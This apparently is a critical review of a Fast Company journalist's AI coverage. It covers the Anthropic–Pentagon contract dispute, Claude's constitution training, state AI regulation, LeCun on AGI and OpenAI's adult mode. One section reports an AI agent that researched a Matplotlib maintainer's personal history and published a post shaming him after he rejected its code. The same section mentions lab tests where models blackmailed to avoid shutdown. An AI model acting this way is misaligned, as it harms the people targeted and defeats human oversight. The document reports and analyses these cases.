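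Sullivan infers this from timing and public remarks, not from the text of the contracts, and "strongly" slightly overstates it. OpenAI said it had obtained the same restrictions in a different way. Amodei, whom Sullivan quotes calling the negotiations "safety theater", had just lost the work to OpenAI. Still, Michael later said that OpenAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms, which fits Sullivan's reading. The article of 3 March had gone further, stating as fact that OpenAI's contract was "less legally binding".

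Sullivan's point about surveillance is stronger. Altman announced that the Pentagon would add wording, based on existing American law, to rule out domestic surveillance. Sullivan asks whether surveillance that existing law allows was exactly what Anthropic had objected to, and it was. In his statement, Amodei complains that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to follow current law would still allow this.

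The charge against Altman personally is more debatable. He admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" but said he had been trying to calm the situation. According to Fortune, OpenAI also told its staff about the prospective deal on the Friday, so it was not secret within the company by then. A chief executive can sincerely support a rival's principles while competing for its contract. It is harder to defend telling the public that the first version of the deal contained firm guarantees and then renegotiating it within days. IHRB's *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026), a commentary from a human rights institute, says that the revised terms prohibited mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, but notes that doubts remain about whether such clauses would hold in practice.

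### Support from rival labs

*Anthropic's Pentagon showdown is drawing Silicon Valley into a larger fight* (2026), the last of the four articles, appeared on 11 March and is mostly straight reporting. Thirty-seven researchers had signed an amicus brief, a submission by outsiders to a case, supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. They included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, 19 people from OpenAI and 10 from Google DeepMind, all in a personal capacity. Fortune (2026) reported that the brief warned that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI. The brief was more persuasive than corporate support would have been because it came from employees of companies that stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Microsoft also filed a brief, but IHRB points out that it builds Anthropic's technology into products it sells to the military.

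Sullivan says the supply-chain label meant Anthropic could no longer do business with the government or its contractors. That describes the orders Trump and Hegseth announced on 27 February better than it describes the formal designation. Amodei says in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that, for customers, the letter of 4 March covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

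The article's main claim is that a contract dispute had become "a test of whether the government can effectively blacklist an American AI company" for limiting the use of its technology. This was a good reading of the case, and two courts later disagreed on much the same question. The California court accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers but found that it had gone much further than that to make an example of a critic. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Shortly after the blacklisting, the Pentagon had told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

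The D.C. Circuit majority treated the dispute as one over a refused contract term, whereas the California judge had seen retaliation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that the 2018 law covers the risk that a supplier might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the supplier's motives, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deliberate deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that, under the majority's reading, the company that replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

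## Articles on AI behaviour, general intelligence and regulation

The limits at issue in the Pentagon dispute were contract terms, but most of what Claude will and won't do depends on how Anthropic trains it. Sullivan had devoted a whole issue of AI Decoded to that subject a month before Hegseth's ultimatum.

### Amanda Askell on Claude's constitution

The issue of 22 January 2026 is an interview with Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads Anthropic's personality alignment team. The day before, Anthropic had published a new version of its document on Claude's values and behaviour, which it calls Claude's constitution. The document is more than 20,000 words long, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication that also interviewed Askell on its podcast.

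People who followed Anthropic closely already knew about the document. The programmer Simon Willison recounts that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values. The text wasn't in the instructions that accompany each conversation. The model seemed to have learned it during training, and Askell quickly confirmed that Anthropic had used it in training.

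How a document gets into a model is the main thing Askell explains in Fast Company's *A Q&A with Amanda Askell, the lead author of Anthropic's new 'constitution'*. The process works roughly like this:

1. Claude writes practice material. It invents situations in which the constitution might matter and thinks through what the document would recommend. This is synthetic data, meaning training text that a model writes rather than people.
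2. The model trains on that material, so that it learns what the constitution contains and how it applies.
3. Anthropic gives the model the full constitution and several possible responses to a request, and has it work out which of them fit.
4. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of whatever earns a good score, then makes the fitting responses more likely.

Suppose a user wants Claude to agree that a reckless investment is safe. The first two steps would teach Claude what the constitution recommends when honesty conflicts with pleasing the user. The last two would make Claude more likely to answer honestly when a real user asks.

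Sullivan says little in his own voice in this question-and-answer piece, but his introduction says Anthropic uses the constitution "to govern the outputs of its models". That slightly overstates the document's effect, since a company can train its model to be honest and still end up with one that sometimes lies. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, call it a description of Anthropic's "intentions" for Claude, although they also write that it directly shapes the model's behaviour. The headline calls Askell "the lead author", but the document lists two lead authors, Askell and Joe Carlsmith, and credits "several Claude models" as contributors. Lawfare's hosts made a similar simplification when they called Askell the primary author.

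Sullivan presses Askell on method in the interview, a good choice for Fast Company's readers. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), published the day before, describes the company's bet that a model trained to reason about values will be safer than one that only follows guardrails. The steps Askell describes show what this training involves in practice.

Describing the training doesn't show whether it works. In the third step, the model that is learning the constitution also judges which responses comply with it. If it misreads a passage, training could reinforce the misreading. A model might also learn to recognise the answers Anthropic wants without acting the same way in situations that its training never covered. Someone, ideally outside Anthropic, has to test the finished model to find out.

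In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi also asks who controls the text. Anthropic says it expects to revise the document and that parts may come to look deeply wrong. Zvi wants Anthropic to commit to at least consulting Askell and the latest Claude Opus model on any change, and to saying publicly if it overrules either of them. Knowing how the training works doesn't help answer this question, which is about power within a company.

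### The agent that attacked an engineer

Three weeks later, Sullivan reported on a case of AI behaviour outside the laboratory. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a software library that Python programmers use to draw charts. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make the code run faster. Shambaugh closed the submission because the project doesn't accept contributions from AI agents. The agent then looked up his coding history and personal information and published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping. The post speculated that he felt threatened and was wondering, "If an AI can do this, what's my value?"

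Fast Company's *An AI agent just tried to shame a software engineer*, published on 13 February, relies mainly on the agent's post and Shambaugh's account of it. Sullivan mostly adds tone, as in his aside that the agent has a blog "because why not". Shambaugh was alarmed, writing that an AI had "attempted to bully its way into your software by attacking my reputation". He knew of no earlier case of this kind of misaligned behaviour outside a test. Sullivan attributes to him the view that this was a dangerous new twist in AI's evolution, and doesn't draw a lesson of his own. The headline is less careful, since "tried to shame" assumes the motive.

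Whether the agent was misaligned depends on what its operator told it to do. *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Shambaugh's summary, which describes an agent "of unknown ownership" that acted autonomously. But if Shambaugh didn't know who ran the agent, he couldn't know what instructions it had been given. Daniel Feenberg, a reader, made this objection in a comment on Schneier's post, arguing that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt.

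The distinction matters because "misaligned" means that an AI system is pursuing something its developers or users don't want. If the owner told the agent to attack anyone who rejected its code, the agent was following instructions, and a person was harassing Shambaugh with a new tool. The remedy would be to make owners identifiable and hold them responsible. If the agent came up with the attack itself, the fault lies at least partly in the model or in how someone set it up, though the blog post would read the same in either case.

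Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* is more dismissive, calling the post a feeble attempt at a smear. It recommends assuming, for now, that stories of malevolent AI may be exaggerated, partly because Anthropic benefits from seeming to protect the public from its own product. That suspicion is reasonable when a company publicises its own alarming experiments, but less so here, because the target of the attack reported it.

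Shambaugh was more worried about what such posts could do later. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* describes his example of an employer whose AI screening tool finds the agent's article and flags him as prejudiced. He also pointed to Anthropic's tests in which models used blackmail to avoid being shut down, scenarios the company had called contrived. MJ Rathbun later posted an apology, but according to Shambaugh it went on submitting code to other projects. The clumsy blog post did limited damage, but thousands of agents could produce such posts at almost no cost, and Shambaugh's concern holds up even if a person was behind this one.

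### Yann LeCun and general intelligence

Four of Sullivan's headlines between 13 November 2025 and 12 March 2026 name Yann LeCun, a critic of the AI labs and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. LeCun was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist when the first of these articles appeared. Sullivan covers him most fully in the 18 December 2025 issue of AI Decoded, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

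Sullivan (2025), in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, the title in Fast Company's South African edition, relays two arguments that are easy to confuse. One is about the concept of general intelligence, which LeCun calls "complete BS" because people aren't general either. Computers beat them at chess, calculators beat them at arithmetic, and many animals are better at some tasks. He says people seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine problems they aren't equipped to think about.

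LeCun's other argument is that large language models, though useful, are unlikely to reach human-level intelligence. He argues that AI needs a different architecture and far richer training material than words, images and code to deal with the physical world as people do. His alternative is the "world model", a system that learns from video and spatial data how its surroundings behave. Sullivan took the remarks about generality from a webcast, and they match what LeCun has said elsewhere. In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called AGI a misnomer because human intelligence is quite specialised, and said that Meta preferred "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI.

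LeCun's argument about the concept is the weaker of the two. Sullivan defines AGI as AI that is as smart as people at a wide range of tasks, and a system could meet that standard without being able to solve every conceivable problem. LeCun's forecast that language models will fall short of human-level intelligence also depends on some such standard. His complaint is about the name, and the labs could accept it without changing their plans.

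Sullivan doesn't endorse either argument. He notes that many people in AI and neuroscience disagree, gives their reply that humans are still generalists compared with a calculator, and writes, "I don't know who's right". However, he doesn't name any of these opponents, while he quotes LeCun at length twice. He is also openly suspicious of the other side, calling AGI "Big AI's biggest sales pitch" and saying companies have used it to win investment, fascinate the tech press and charm policymakers. He seems most drawn to what he describes as LeCun's broader point, that labs should build specific products that do some good.

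LeCun also had a financial interest, which Sullivan disclosed in December by citing a report that LeCun was raising $585 million for a startup. By March the sum had grown to $1.03 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that the company, also called AMI, was valued at $3.5 billion before the new money, and listed Nvidia and Samsung among the investors. The company was less than three months old. The size of the investment shows that wealthy backers thought the idea was worth the risk, but it isn't evidence that language models have reached their limit.

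In *Investors bet $1 billion on AI pioneer Yann LeCun's vision*, Fast Company's 12 March issue, Sullivan summarises LeCun's doubts about language models in almost the same sentence he used in December. By then, Sullivan's own reporting included evidence for and against those doubts. Even the best agent on the Remote Labor Index failed at nearly all the freelance projects, which supported them. The rapid spread of OpenAI's Codex counted against them, since programming is surely one of the valuable tasks that used to need a human brain.

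More evidence against the forecast came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a more powerful Claude model, Mythos. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that the company at first thought models of this class too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding security weaknesses in software, which is well-paid work. LeCun's doubts about high-value mental work now look mistaken, though he may yet be right that world models will handle the physical world better.

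### State laws and the White House

On 26 November 2025 Sullivan addressed who should regulate AI in "Inside the Trump administration's dicey play to block states from regulating AI". A week earlier, Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) had described a draft order that would challenge state laws in court and attach conditions to federal grants. Axios noted that this would have far less force than legislation. A president can't simply cancel a state law by order, because overriding state law with federal law (preemption) generally depends on Congress.

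Trump's December order on AI seeks a "minimally burdensome national standard". Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) judges that the administration's likely legal theories could face significant obstacles in court. A good reason for such a standard is that a company serving the whole country would otherwise have to comply with many different sets of rules. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, had a good answer. In E&E News' *Trump goes to war with states over AI*, he complains that Congress had proposed no coherent scheme and had only tried to stop states from acting for ten years, which he called "an AI amnesty". Rob Bonta, California's Democratic attorney general, also objected.

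"Dicey" was a fair description. According to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026), Congress had rejected preemption twice by April, once in a Senate vote of 99 to 1, and states had enacted 145 AI laws in 2025. The administration had already tried to override state AI laws by order. In June, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was offering to support bills on children's online safety and deepfakes if Congress would override some of those laws.

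### Chatbots as doctors and lawyers

New York's Senate Bill S7263 is an example of these state laws. In *New York lawmakers want AI chatbots to stop pretending to be doctors* (Fast Company, 6 March 2026), Sullivan reports that a committee approved it six to none. The bill would stop chatbots from giving advice that normally requires a licence in any of 15 fields, from medicine and law to land surveying. People harmed by such advice could sue the chatbot's operator, and labelling the chatbot as AI wouldn't protect the operator.

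Sullivan compares the bill with laws in four other states, most of which concern healthcare. California's is the closest, but it targets AI that falsely presents its information as coming from licensed professionals, and it leaves enforcement to state healthcare boards. The comparison supports Sullivan's main judgement that lawmakers are moving from transparency towards the "more consequential" question of whether companies should pay for harm. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reached a similar view the same day, finding that the bill differed most from earlier laws in letting people sue without waiting for a regulator.

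Sullivan's account doesn't mention a large exemption. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* points out that the bill's definition of "proprietor" excludes outside companies that license their technology to others. If a clinic built a chatbot on a model licensed from an AI lab, a patient could sue the clinic but not the lab. A lab that offers a chatbot directly to the public would presumably still count as its proprietor.

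A critic in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* thinks the exemption is misplaced, because the lab often controls the model's training and safety features. The critic also expects opportunistic lawsuits and free-speech challenges, and would prefer a narrow law against chatbots that falsely claim to hold a licence. The word "pretending" in Sullivan's headline fits that narrower law better than it fits S7263, which would also cover a chatbot that says it is a machine and then gives legal advice.

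The bill hadn't become law by April, when the law firm Dechert called its future uncertain and noted that a similar proposal had died in committee in Virginia. Companies still faced risk in the meantime. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission had already ordered DoNotPay, which sold an AI legal service, to stop advertising that it worked like a human lawyer.

### OpenAI's adult mode

On 11 March, Sullivan wrote about OpenAI's second postponement of "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT feature that would let verified adults see less restricted content, including erotica. Fast Company's *OpenAI's delayed 'adult mode' underscores the challenges of age-gating AI* (2026) explains that the plan relies on OpenAI's own model for estimating a user's age. If the model suspects that someone is a minor, ChatGPT restricts violent content and romantic role-play. Adults misjudged as minors can appeal through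 Persona, an identity-checking company. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* confirms this arrangement and says that the appeal involves a selfie.

Sullivan asks how a model can distinguish a 16-year-old at school from a 19-year-old at college when both talk to ChatGPT about similar things. An adult wrongly classed as a child has to send a selfie to a third party, while a child wrongly classed as an adult gets access to erotica and has no reason to report the error.

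The headline links the delay to this problem, but OpenAI said it was concentrating on other improvements to ChatGPT, such as personality and personalisation, and that "getting the experience right" would take more time. Sullivan quotes both statements, so readers can see that the link to age checks is partly his inference. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* supports that inference by reporting that technical trouble had complicated the launch.

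The article also reports that members of OpenAI's own advisory council on well-being warned that erotic conversations could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot or lead to compulsive use. Better age checks wouldn't resolve this objection, because adults can become dependent too. Sullivan wrote that adult mode was still expected that quarter, which had less than three weeks left. But neither of the company statements he quotes includes a date, and the postponement is the last firm outcome on record.

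### Where the record stops

Sullivan's dated articles end on 19 March 2026, just before AI risk became a much bigger story. Mythos first became known through a data leak that month, according to Fortune, and Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June. No article by Sullivan has turned up on Mythos, on later incidents of agents exceeding their limits or on calls to slow AI development. Fast Company kept covering these subjects, and in June it published *How Amanda Askell is teaching Claude to make ethical decisions*, a profile by Sullivan's colleague Rebecca Heilweil (2026).
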